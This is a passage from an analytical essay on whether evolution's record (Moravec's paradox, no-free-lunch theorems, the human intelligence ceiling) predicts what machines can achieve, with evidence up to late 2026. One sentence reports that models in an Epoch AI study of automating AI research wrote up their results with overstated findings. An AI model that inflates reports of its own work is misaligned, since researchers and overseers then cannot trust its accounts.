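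Catastrophic forgetting seems to be a limit of one way of training, since brains avoid it and engineers can reduce it. Slow forgetting is more likely to limit every mind, because a memory of fixed size that keeps taking in new information must eventually lose some of the old, whatever it is made of. Engineers can delay that loss by adding memory to a machine, which is difficult to do with a brain.

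## Have machines found hard what evolution found hard?

If a capability's absence in other animals means it is hard to build, machines should be slowest to gain the capabilities that only people have. Seeing and walking should come early, because so many animals do both, and mathematics should come last. For decades, roughly the opposite happened. A program proved theorems in logic in 1956, and in 1997 a computer that needed a person to move its pieces beat the world chess champion.

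In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) described this pattern, now called Moravec's paradox. It was fairly easy to make computers match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been sensing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and selection has made them extremely good at it. Abstract thought, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", may be less than 100,000 years old. It feels hard because people are still bad at it, so a machine needs much less skill to equal them.

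Moravec's view almost reverses the argument from absence. If he is right, evolution has hardly begun to improve a capability that appeared once and recently, so engineers should find the human version easy to match. Both views can be partly right, because producing a capability for the first time is a different problem from matching the best existing version.

### Old skills under strong selection

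Erdil (2024) argues in *Moravec's paradox and its implications* that a skill's age alone cannot explain the pattern. Animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil adds a second condition, that doing better at the skill must have greatly raised survival or reproduction. Seeing and moving meet both conditions. He thinks communication meets only the first, because being good at it brings little advantage when everyone else is bad at it.

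Erdil also argues that the genome is too small to store the strength of every synapse in the brain. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so recording the strength of each in one byte would take 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, which comes to at most 750 megabytes. Evolution can therefore only have improved the brain's layout, its basic instincts and the way it learns.

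Erdil estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^23 to 10^25 operations in its first 30 years. The largest training runs of 2026 probably use at least 100 times as many operations, and far more data. He infers that the brain must have better methods for some tasks, and expects these to be tasks for which selection has been strong for a long time.

In December 2024 he used this account to forecast that machines would first take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, writing novels and composing music, and large parts of senior management. He expected them to take longer to replace car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. Two years later, AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, while people still do most plumbing and surgery. The forecast looks right so far, at least for mathematics and software. But programs were already improving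 quickly at both when he made it, so someone who knew nothing about evolution could have predicted the same order.

Erdil also suggests looking at how much people differ. Long selection leaves little variation, so nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as anyone else's, but one mathematician may easily produce ten times as much as another. Tasks with a wide gap between typical and best performers should therefore be automated sooner. One reader of the essay objected that hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast, however hard they trained. Another replied that walking and running are the better test, since an ordinary 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours and the best runners need about two. The measure evidently depends on which version of a skill one chooses, so it is a rough guide at best.

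### Were the tasks picked to fit?

In January 2026, Narayanan objected in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody had ever tested the paradox. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright a picture is or playing noughts and crosses. Many others are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading an undeciphered script. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are easy for one and hard for the other, because tasks that are easy for both are dull and tasks that are hard for both seem hopeless.

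A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose tasks are either easy or hard for people and either easy or hard for machines, with 1,000 tasks in each of the four groups, so the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated. Researchers discuss every task that is easy for one and hard for the other, but only 50 from each of the other two groups. Of the 1,050 tasks they discuss that are easy for people, 1,000 are hard for machines. The paradox would seem to hold for 95% of these tasks, although in the full set only half of the tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines.

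This is a good reason not to use the paradox as a general rule. It weakens Moravec's original comparison less, because that comparison concerned a few skills that nearly every person has. Vision was hard to build into machines even if researchers chose to discuss it because it interested them.

Narayanan also argues that vision stopped being a good example around 2012, when neural networks suddenly became much better at recognising objects. Most of the scientific ideas behind them dated from the 1980s, but the networks didn't improve this much until researchers ran them on graphics chips. This is consistent with Moravec's explanation, because a highly refined skill may be the kind that takes a lot of computation to match. But it means that such a skill can be infeasible for decades and then become feasible within a year or two. Machines also still don't match people on every visual task.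 GPT-5.5 did far worse than people on tasks that require looking back at a picture many times.

The other half of the paradox, that reasoning is easy for machines, also needs qualifying. Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, which could plan how to stack blocks in a world with a few fixed rules. These programs failed outside such worlds because they lacked common sense. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning may not be a separate skill that a machine could learn without the older abilities it depends on.

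### What flight shows about matching evolution

Choosing the tasks before looking at the results is one way to avoid picking only those that fit a theory. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) proposed doing this to compare evolution and engineering on 32 problems, from pumping blood to sticking to surfaces. For each problem, the plan was to record how long engineers took to match evolution's best design and how efficient their first equally good version was. The paper reported no results, but the history of flight is documented well enough to try the method.

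The first powered aeroplane flew in 1903. Within ten years, aeroplanes were faster than any bird in level flight, but engineers needed about 43 years to match the distance birds can fly. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit, a wading bird, flew about 13,500 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania without landing. No aeroplane flew that far without refuelling until 1946.

Efficiency gives a third answer: a godwit and a Boeing 747-400 spend roughly the same energy to move each kilogram a kilometre, though the airliner is about 17 times as fast. A godwit can set off with fat making up about half its weight, and it burns most of that on the way. The 747-400 has a similar range, and fuel makes up about 45% of its full take-off weight. Fat and jet fuel contain similar amounts of energy per kilogram. But no airliner can heal a damaged wing or find its own fuel on a mudflat. Powered flight evolved separately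 in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats. That might have suggested to an engineer in 1900 that flight was easy, but it would not have shown which of these measures would take ten years to match and which would take much longer.

### Evolutionary age or quick feedback

Narayanan offers another explanation, that the difficulty of a task for a machine depends on whether the machine can get plenty of examples or quick, reliable feedback, and has little to do with evolutionary history. A chess program can play millions of games and get each result at once. Nobody can grade millions of legal arguments quickly and accurately, so a program cannot train on them in the same way.

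Machines have succeeded early in mathematics, but this doesn't show which explanation is right, because both predict it. Mathematics is recent in evolutionary terms, and a computer can check a formal proof. In November 2026 mathematicians and AI systems proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. GeekRadar reported in December 2026, in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. A proof-checking program verified the main result.

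The explanations differ on old skills for which there are many examples. People have labelled millions of photographs, and machines could recognise objects long before they could do advanced mathematics. Driving also depends mainly on old skills, seeing and controlling movement, and Narayanan describes self-driving cars as already much safer than human drivers. If evolutionary age were the main obstacle, we would not expect machines to have managed either object recognition or driving before research mathematics.

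They also make different predictions about recent skills that are hard to check, such as open-ended research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated their findings. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally studied the questions rejected both results. The models in these studies were not the strongest of late 2026, and two newer ones did better on Epoch AI's task, though they already knew of the human method. Still, research is as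 recent a skill as mathematics, so AI's slower progress in research fits the feedback explanation better.

Handling objects is a harder case to interpret. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes they had not trained in, but the robots still made many mistakes. Moravec would point to the long evolution of hands and eyes. Another possible explanation is a shortage of training data. The company had only about 400 hours of recordings of its mobile robots doing housework, to which it added data from other robots and the internet. Written sources also cover skills like gripping a wet glass far less thoroughly than they cover algebra. Better robots trained on far more recordings would help to show which explanation matters more.

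Brains seem to have a real advantage in learning from few examples. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by early adolescence. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, or roughly 100,000 times as much language. The comparison is not quite fair, because the child benefits from learning methods that evolution refined and also learns by seeing, touching and asking questions.

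Once trained, however, machines can now learn some new tasks quickly. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026) is a set of small games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal. At its launch, people could solve every game, while the leading models scored under 1%. In November, according to ARC Prize results quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one. The low scores in March were therefore not a sign of a lasting barrier. But the test measures how fast a model learns after a vast amount of training, so it doesn't show that a machine could manage with only as much experience as a child has. The leading models also don't keep learning as they work, as people do.

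### Does a general learner face too many possibilities?

Some researchers went beyond predicting the order of progress and argued that a general learning system could not work at all. Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, summarised a case they had made at length in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* (1992). A mind with nothing but general-purpose mechanisms, they argued, could not have solved the problems our ancestors had to solve. It would need many specialised mechanisms, each suited to a problem such as choosing food, avoiding predators or recognising relatives. They gave three reasons:

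1. No general measure of success tracks fitness. Avoiding sex with relatives is adaptive, but avoiding helping them is not, so a learner cannot carry the same rule from one situation to the other.
2. Some important relationships show up only over many generations, so no individual can observe them in one lifetime.
3. The number of possible actions and interpretations grows so fast that a learner without built-in guidance is paralysed. *Evolution of Domain-Generality* describes this as an organism that could do any of an infinite number of things at any moment, with nothing to indicate which problems it needs to solve.

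Language models are a fair test of how much a general method can learn. Developers first train a network to predict the next piece of text, then usually adjust it with feedback on its answers. They don't build in separate mechanisms for law, cooking and chemistry, but the same network can learn about all three. This refutes the broad claim that general learning must fail because the real world is too complex.

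The model is not quite a counterexample to Cosmides and Tooby's argument, which was about what an animal needs to survive. Developers give the model its measure of success, so it doesn't have to discover one that tracks fitness. It also isn't limited to what one individual can observe, because it learns from what many generations have recorded. For example, it can learn the risks of inbreeding from a textbook, though no hunter-gatherer could observe enough families to measure them.

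The third difficulty depends on how a system searches. A learner that tried long sequences of actions blindly would make no progress, but backpropagation does not search blindly, and what a network learns from one case affects its response to similar ones. A network's design also makes some patterns easier to learn than others, so even a "general" learner has some guidance, though this guidance can be much broader than a mechanism for detecting snakes or cheats.

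Specialised mechanisms do not remove the explosion of possibilities either, because something has to find the right set of them. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) treats this search as a task for evolution. Each mechanism responds to only a few features of a situation, and the set has to produce good enough actions on average. The paper caps the number of mechanisms at a third of the number of situations, so that the set cannot store an answer for each situation.

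They proved that this task is at least as hard as a well-known puzzle called exact cover. Given a class of children and a list of permitted teams of three, the puzzle is to choose teams so that every child is in exactly one. This is easy with six children, but no known method is fast on every list when there are hundreds. By contrast, a mind that considers every possible action and picks the best would be easy to evolve in this sense, because a short program describes it, but it would take far too long to decide.

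The explosion of possibilities therefore moves from the animal's lifetime to its evolutionary history. The proof, like others of its kind, concerns the worst cases. Rich and colleagues themselves suspect that the world is "friendly" and mostly presents tasks that minds and evolution can solve. If so, a general learner could benefit too, and counting the possibilities is not enough to show that it would fail.

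### A proof that human-like AI is out of reach

In 2024 some of the same researchers turned this kind of mathematics on AI itself. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claimed to prove that no practical method can learn human-like behaviour from data. They imagined an engineer with perfect data and any learning method that people might ever invent. The data consist of situations, each described by up to n yes-or-no facts, together with something a person did in that situation. The engineer has to find a program of limited size whose behaviour meets this condition:

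share of situations with a human-like response ≥ chance + a small margin

Chance here is the number of human-like responses divided by the number of possible responses. If 2 of 100 possible responses are human-like, guessing succeeds 2% of the time, and the program only has to do slightly better. The margin over chance may shrink as n grows, but no faster than something like 1/n² or 1/n³. The learning method also doesn't have to succeed every time.

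The proof relies on a puzzle about an unknown source that produces strings of ones and zeros, each with a label of 0 or 1. Either some short, fast program predicts every label correctly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than guessing. The computer scientist Hirahara showed in 2022 that no fast method can always tell which is true, given standard assumptions. The argument then runs as follows:

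1. Suppose that a fast method for learning human-like behaviour exists.
2. Give it examples from the unknown source, as if the strings were situations and the labels were behaviour.
3. Test the program it produces on new examples, and repeat the whole process several times.
4. If one of the programs beats chance, a perfect program exists. If none does, there is almost certainly no good program.

The method would then solve Hirahara's puzzle quickly, which is impossible, so no such method exists. Van Rooij and colleagues concluded that any AI built in the next few decades would be at best a "decoy" that fails to capture human behaviour even approximately.

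Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, located the error in the second step. A method that learns from human behaviour does not have to work on data from an arbitrary source, which might produce its labels with a cryptographic function designed to look random. Human behaviour is highly structured, since chess players follow the rules of chess and speakers mostly follow grammar. The proof shows that no method can learn from every source, which computer scientists already knew. Nobody has shown that human behaviour is one of the sources where learning fails.

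The same reasoning would imply that no machine can learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to test image recognition, or even to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Machines have sorted ImageNet photographs since 2012. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is possible. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human behaviour precisely and show that no network design suits it particularly well.

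This objection seems decisive against the proof. Children are further evidence against it, since they learn to behave like the people around them within a few years. They start with learning methods that evolution supplied, and they can act as well as observe, but they still show that some learner of practical size can manage the task. The genome's 750 megabytes also put a rough limit on how much inherited information that learner needs. We still don't know how hard it is to find a suitable starting point.

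The theorem also implies less about particular machines than van Rooij and colleagues suggest. It concerns how fast the difficulty grows as situations become more complex, so it does not show that a machine must fail at any given level of complexity. Predicting the next word in human writing is a small case of predicting human behaviour, and language models do it far better than chance.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) raises a difficulty for the view that no physical process could produce language users in a practical amount of time. Evolution is a physical process, and it produced people. Either the task is easier than claimed, perhaps because something most computer scientists believe about hard problems is false, or something extraordinarily unlikely happened on Earth. Guerzhoy finds the second option less believable. This may dismiss luck too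 quickly, because if intelligence required such luck, every observer would find it in their own past. But the luck would have been in evolution finding the design, and it would not prevent engineers from learning from the people who now exist.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a broader claim of impossibility in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no mathematical model can capture. They also argue that high test scores partly reflect flawed tests and training data that contained the answers. The warning about tests is reasonable, but it does not apply when a machine proves a theorem that nobody had proved before. The argument about models matters less when we define a capability by its result, because a machine can do what people do without accurately modelling a person.

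### Relations between relations

In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), the psychologists Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli argued that only people can reason about relations between relations. A pigeon can learn that two pictures are the same. Recognizing that a pair of identical circles is like a pair of identical squares, because the shapes in each pair match, is harder. Analogies and much of science depend on comparisons like this. Crows passed a test of this kind in 2015, though critics suggested that the birds might have been comparing how varied the pictures looked.

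Penn and colleagues thought this ability needed special machinery to track which thing plays which role, as in "the dog chases the cat". They believed ordinary neural networks lacked this machinery and favoured models whose designers had built it in. If they were right, the gap between people and other animals would be a warning to engineers that general training was not enough.

Holyoak later helped to test this in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023), written with Webb and Lu. GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, matched or beat university students on most of the paper's analogy problems, including a text version of the pattern puzzles in intelligence tests. Lewis and Mitchell then gave similar models letter puzzles with a scrambled alphabet. In the normal alphabet, if "abcd" changes to "abce", then "ijkl" should change to "ijkm", but a new letter order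 changes the answer. People did much better than the models on the scrambled alphabets, which suggested that the models relied partly on familiar sequences. Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the new puzzles also required counting positions in the alphabet, and that GPT-4 could solve them when it was able to run code.

The result is less doubtful with later models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar visual puzzles that require finding abstract rules, compared with 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025.

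Penn and colleagues may still have been right that reasoning about relations requires a way to attach things to roles. The position index that Assouel and colleagues found in vision-language models does a similar job, and nobody had built it in. If general training can produce such a mechanism, engineers don't have to design it. Its absence in other animals would then show only that their brains and lives did not lead to it.

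### Language without a body

Children learn words while looking, touching and moving, and many philosophers and psychologists have concluded that language depends on having a body. In 2020 the linguists Bender and Koller illustrated a version of this claim with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands send messages through an undersea cable, and a very clever octopus listens in. It learns which replies usually follow which messages and eventually takes one person's place. Then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and she has only some sticks. The octopus cannot give useful advice because it has never encountered a bear or a stick.

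Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. Guerzhoy classifies this as a claim that such training is the wrong kind of process, which no amount of data or computation could fix. That makes the claim hard to test. Bender and Koller's practical prediction about useful advice is much easier to check, and it turned out to be wrong. Within a few years, models trained mainly on text could answer questions about bears, sticks and many other things they had never seen. They had a large advantage over the octopus, because they were trained on descriptions by millions of people, while the octopus had only the messages of two.

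Language models do seem to miss something by not having a body. In 2025 Xu and colleagues compared how people and language models rated about 4,400 words on qualities such as how emotional they are and how much they involve sight, the hands or the feet. The models agreed with people best on qualities unrelated to the senses, less well on the senses and worst on movement. Models also trained on images agreed better with people about vision. A body, or at least a camera, may therefore improve a machine's understanding of some words, but a machine can use language fluently and usefully without one.

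### Predictions and outcomes

| Prediction | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Human abstract reasoning is recent and should be easy to match (Moravec) | Machines prove famous theorems, but did poorly in tests of open-ended research |
| Seeing and moving are ancient and should be hard to match (Moravec) | Machines recognise objects and drive cars, but do badly at active looking and still struggle with housework |
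| Software and mathematics will be automated before plumbing and surgery (Erdil) | Correct so far |
| A purely general learner cannot cope with real-world complexity (Cosmides and Tooby) | One training method covers very many subjects, with a measure of success that people supply |
| Reasoning about relations needs special machinery (Penn and colleagues) | General training is enough, though it may create such machinery inside the network |
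| Language needs a body (Bender and Koller, among others) | Models trained mainly on text use language fluently, but agree less with people about movement |
| No practical method can learn human-like behaviour from data (van Rooij and colleagues) | The proof does not apply to human data in particular, and models predict human writing far better than chance |

The predictions that failed most clearly were claims that something could not work at all. Moravec's and Erdil's claims about relative difficulty have done better. But the list is short and includes only arguments that became well known, so counting the failures would repeat the mistake that Narayanan criticised.

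### Learning from what people wrote

Most of these successes depended on human writing. Evolution had to produce language where none existed, whereas engineers began with trillions of words that people had already written. Language models therefore show that a machine can learn language from people who already have it, but not that language is easy to originate, so they barely change the probability that there was an evolutionary barrier.

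To study that question, researchers would have to start with machines that had no human language and see what they developed. Small experiments of this kind have given mixed results. In 2017 Kottur and colleagues trained pairs of programs to exchange information about objects that differed in shape, colour and style. They soon communicated successfully, but their codes often had no separate words for "red" and "square". The programs developed something like a word for each property only when the researchers sharply limited the vocabulary and took away one program's memory of the conversation.

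People do much better at creating language. When Nicaragua opened new schools for deaf children in the late 1970s, the children had no common sign language. Within a few decades, successive groups of pupils had created one with its own grammar. This shows that people can create a language, and the success of language models is no reason to think that machines can too. It does not show that language was easy to evolve, because the children already had human brains.

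Human examples matter less when a program can score its own attempts. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. The mathematical results of 2026 are an intermediate case. The models had learned from human mathematics, but the proofs they found were not in their training data, and a proof checker could reject mistakes.

Learning from human examples is a good method for an engineer who only wants the result, and it has already shown that there is no design barrier to fluent language. Engineers cannot use it in the same way for a capability that neither people nor animals have, because there are no examples. They would then need a reliable way to score attempts, or enough understanding to work out a design in advance.

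## Does the absence of minds above ours show that there is a ceiling?

Nobody has ever found a mind far more capable than a person's, and some writers doubt that anyone could build one. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued in an essay for Wired that superhuman AI is a myth. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel developed the argument a few months later in The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch*. Put together, their case runs roughly as follows:

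1. Intelligence is a collection of different abilities, so minds do not form a ladder with people near the top.
2. Making a mind better at some tasks makes it worse at others.
3. Evolution has already struck a good balance between these abilities in people.
4. A mind much better than ours at everything is therefore very unlikely.

Kelly supports the first premise by arguing that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which no person could do. He supports the second with an example from engineering, the Swiss army knife, which does many jobs but none of them very well. Hoel asks us to imagine an organism fitter than every other species in that species' own habitat. It would have to stand more heat than bacteria from deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel thinks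 we can define such a creature but that it could never exist, and he thinks the same of a mind that plays perfect Go, tells funny stories and factors enormous numbers.

The third premise is the weakest. Kelly only asks, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?", and Hoel does not argue for it either. Without it, the conclusion does not follow, because trade-offs are unavoidable only for a mind that is as good as its resources allow. If people are well short of that point, a machine could be better than us at everything and still face trade-offs of its own. One reader of Hoel's essay made the analogy that nothing can go faster than light, but people have still built machines much faster than a runner.

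### The no-free-lunch theorem

Hoel's mathematical support comes from Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. They considered problems with a finite number of possible solutions, each of which has one of a finite number of values. A problem is a function f that gives every solution its value. A search method tries a solution, learns its value, and uses everything it has seen so far to choose another solution it has not tried. The theorem states that for any two methods a and b, and any number of tries m:

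sum over all f of P(v | f, m, a) = sum over all f of P(v | f, m, b)

Here v is any list of m values, and P is the probability that the method finds exactly those values in that order. So if all possible problems are weighted equally, any score based only on the values found has the same average for every method. A method that beats random search on some problems must do worse than random search on the others.

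An example with three boxes in a row shows how this works. Each box holds a nut (1) or is empty (0), and an animal may open two. Two search methods, the clump-seeker and the spacer, both start with the left box. The clump-seeker then opens the middle box if it found a nut and the right box if it didn't. The spacer does the opposite.

| Boxes | Nuts found by the clump-seeker | Nuts found by the spacer |
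|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 1 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Now suppose that nuts lie in clumps, so that the two alternating patterns, 0 1 0 and 1 0 1, never occur. Across the six remaining patterns, the clump-seeker averages 1.17 nuts and the spacer 0.83. If only the two alternating patterns occurred, the clump-seeker would average 0.5 nuts and the spacer 1.5.

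According to Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, all methods tie on a set of equally likely problems if and only if shuffling the values of any problem in the set always gives a problem that is also in the set. The clumpy world doesn't meet this condition because it contains 1 1 0 but not 1 0 1. Of the 255 ways to choose one or more of the eight patterns, only 15 meet it, and the share becomes negligible for larger problems.

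Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, writes that the theorems never implied that all problems are equally likely, but warns that having some problems more likely than others does not by itself favour any particular method. An animal that knows only that nuts follow some pattern has no reason to prefer the clump-seeker to the spacer. To choose between them, it has to know, or have inherited, something about the pattern.

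### Does the theorem apply to minds?

Nearly all the problems in the theorem's average have no pattern. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure pattern by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data. At most about one in 500,000 strings of ones and zeros has a program even 20 bits shorter than the string itself. But real-world data usually compress well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the theorem trivial because it only rules out beating brute-force search on random problems.

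Different parts of the real world also seem to share some of the same simple structure. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as clicks and airline delays, rearranged them as images, and gave them to networks designed for photographs. The networks learned to make useful predictions even though the tables had none of the spatial structure of a photograph. One learner can therefore do well in many fields by favouring simple patterns. It does badly on patternless problems, but this hardly matters because no learner can do well on those.

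The theorem also compares only methods that get the same number of tries. Wolpert and Macready say that measures such as elapsed time are outside its scope. An animal quick enough to open all three boxes would find 1.5 nuts on average, and would find at least as many as either slower animal in every row of the table. A faster mind can therefore be better on every problem without contradicting the theorem.

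Hoel accepts that the theorem covers all possible problems regardless of how likely they are, so he relies on a looser "No Free Lunch principle", which he thinks holds across evolution, engineering and intelligence. The human brain fits this principle poorly. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research non-profit, responds to another writer who had used the theorem in a similar way. It points out that human brains do better than those of other primates in an extremely broad range of environments, including the Moon, for which natural selection never prepared anyone. Humans did give up some things for their brains, but they did not become worse than chimpanzees at half of all useful mental tasks.

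Some researchers who accept the principle draw the opposite conclusion about people. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that a system with limited resources does best when it concentrates on a few tasks. They expect a machine that folds both proteins and laundry to do worse at each than a specialist would. They consider people specialists too, shaped by the needs of survival, and so easy to beat at other tasks. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who is perhaps the best human chess player ever but is bad at chess by the standards of computers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that brains are extremely general, because they could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Neither view implies that people are near a maximum.

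### Why are people not smarter already?

Two psychologists at the University of Basel asked in 2011 why people had not already evolved the abilities that memory and attention drugs promise. They answered that a mind has to balance competing demands, both within a single task and between tasks.

Attention shows the balance within a task. Suppose someone is picking berries, and each bush yields less the longer they stay. They pick a share 1 − e^(−0.6t) of a bush's berries in t minutes, and the walk to the next bush takes five. (The psychologists used the same curve, in seconds, for attention to a goal.) Their rate is:

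bushes picked per minute = (1 − e^(−0.6t)) / (t + 5)

Leaving each bush after one minute gives a rate of 0.075, after three minutes 0.104, and after ten minutes 0.067. A drug that makes people persist for longer would help someone who leaves after one minute but harm someone who already stays for three. Experiments with real drugs have found something similar. In one, modafinil, which keeps people alert, improved performance only among participants with lower IQs. In another, amphetamines helped people who had scored badly on a word-association task but impaired those who had scored well.

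The evidence for trade-offs between tasks is more varied. Solomon Shereshevskii, a Russian whose memory seemed to have no limit, complained that he was bad at remembering faces because he noticed every change of expression. People who can hold a lot in mind at once often fail to hear their own name in a background conversation. Savants have a spectacular skill in one area and often serious difficulties in others. The psychologists considered a drug-enhanced "supermind" that is better in every way extremely unlikely, though they did not claim that the human mind is optimal or cannot be improved.

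The attention experiments are good evidence that more focus is not always better, but they do not imply a ceiling. Someone who picked and walked twice as fast would still have a best time to leave each bush, but their rate at that time would be about double, 0.209 instead of 0.104. A machine could also run one copy that concentrates and another that watches for interruptions. The trade-offs between tasks would matter more if they held for every kind of mind, but much of the evidence for them comes from unusual individuals such as Shereshevskii, whose trouble with faces may have come from the way his particular memory worked.

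### Organic lunches

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply to Kelly and Hoel from 2017, grants that no mind can be perfect at everything. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that most of the costs people pay for intelligence come from being animals:

- A larger brain needs more food, gives off more heat and has to fit through the birth canal.
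- Smaller, more tightly packed neurons would communicate faster, but human neurons are already close to the size at which they start to fire at random.
- People evolved to succeed in groups. Being likeable and relying on cleverer friends can work better than being clever, and some of our biases may help us socially while making our reasoning worse.

The reply also points out that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do better than average on others. We would not expect this if every gain in one ability came at the expense of another.

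This correlation does not disprove trade-offs. Rich people tend to have both larger houses and more expensive cars, although anyone who spends more on a house has less left for a car. People may likewise differ in some overall resource, such as the health of their brains, and still have to divide it between abilities. But in that case, most people have less of the resource than the best-endowed people do, so they must be below even the limit set by human biology. A machine's builders can also increase its resources by buying more chips.

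Some trade-offs may be only temporary for a machine. If a good memory interferes with creative thinking, a person cannot switch the memory off, but the reply suggests that an artificial mind could turn such abilities on and off to suit the task. This answers Hoel's comparison with an organism quite well, since a computer can load a different program, while an orca cannot swap its body for a bacterium's when the water gets hot.

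### The first species to build a civilisation

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gives another reason to doubt that people are near a maximum. If intelligence rose gradually among our ancestors, the first of them able to build a civilisation would have started building one before evolution made them cleverer. We should therefore expect our intelligence to be not far above the minimum that a civilisation requires, wherever the maximum is.

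Evolution has had little time to raise human intelligence since farming began roughly 10,000 years ago. That is about 400 generations, and a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% takes thousands of generations to become common.

But people with brains about as large as ours lived some 300,000 years ago, long before farming. That is 12,000 generations, enough for such a mutation to spread to more than half the population. If still larger brains had been a net advantage to foragers, selection had time to favour them. People may therefore be close to a local optimum, but it is an optimum for animals that had to find their own food and give birth.

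The absence of animals smarter than humans is very weak evidence for a ceiling. Only one lineage has reached human-level intelligence, so only one has been in a position to go far beyond it. If that lineage would have had a 10% chance of doing so by now without a ceiling, the fact that it hasn't would raise an initial 0.30 probability of a ceiling to only 0.32.

### Beyond the best people

The strongest evidence against a ceiling at the human level comes from machines. Chess programs have been better than every human player for about two decades, without human help during a game. However, chess has fixed rules and a small board, so people could still have been near the limit in less confined kinds of thought.

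Mathematics is a much harder test. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced the long-sought proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026. He found it by working with the company's model Claude and published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At 100 lines a day, one person would need about 465 years to write them. On 21 November, independent mathematicians announced that several checking programs had confirmed the proof. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

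Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis together. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof therefore shows that a person with a machine can go beyond what people had managed alone. An internal OpenAI model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture is more direct evidence about machines.

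Mathematicians might have found these proofs themselves in another century or two, so the machines' advantage could be speed and persistence more than a new kind of thought. That difference matters little if we define a capability by its result, and by that definition human ability is not the ceiling in chess or in proving theorems.

These results also count against Hoel's claim that specialists will outcompete any general system. Claude is a general language model, and people also use it to write software and answer everyday questions. Hoel has since added a note to his essay granting that single systems now do well at many tasks without switching between separate modules. He expects AI as general as a person within his lifetime, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

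### Breadth, and limits further up

According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, people typically use "superintelligence" for a system that exceeds human intelligence in practically all domains. No machine met that definition in late 2026, when the best models still did badly at open-ended research and at some visual tasks that people find easy. Kelly's prediction that no single entity will do everything better than we do has therefore not failed yet. He compared minds to industrial machines, which together surpass people at running, lifting and cutting, although no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

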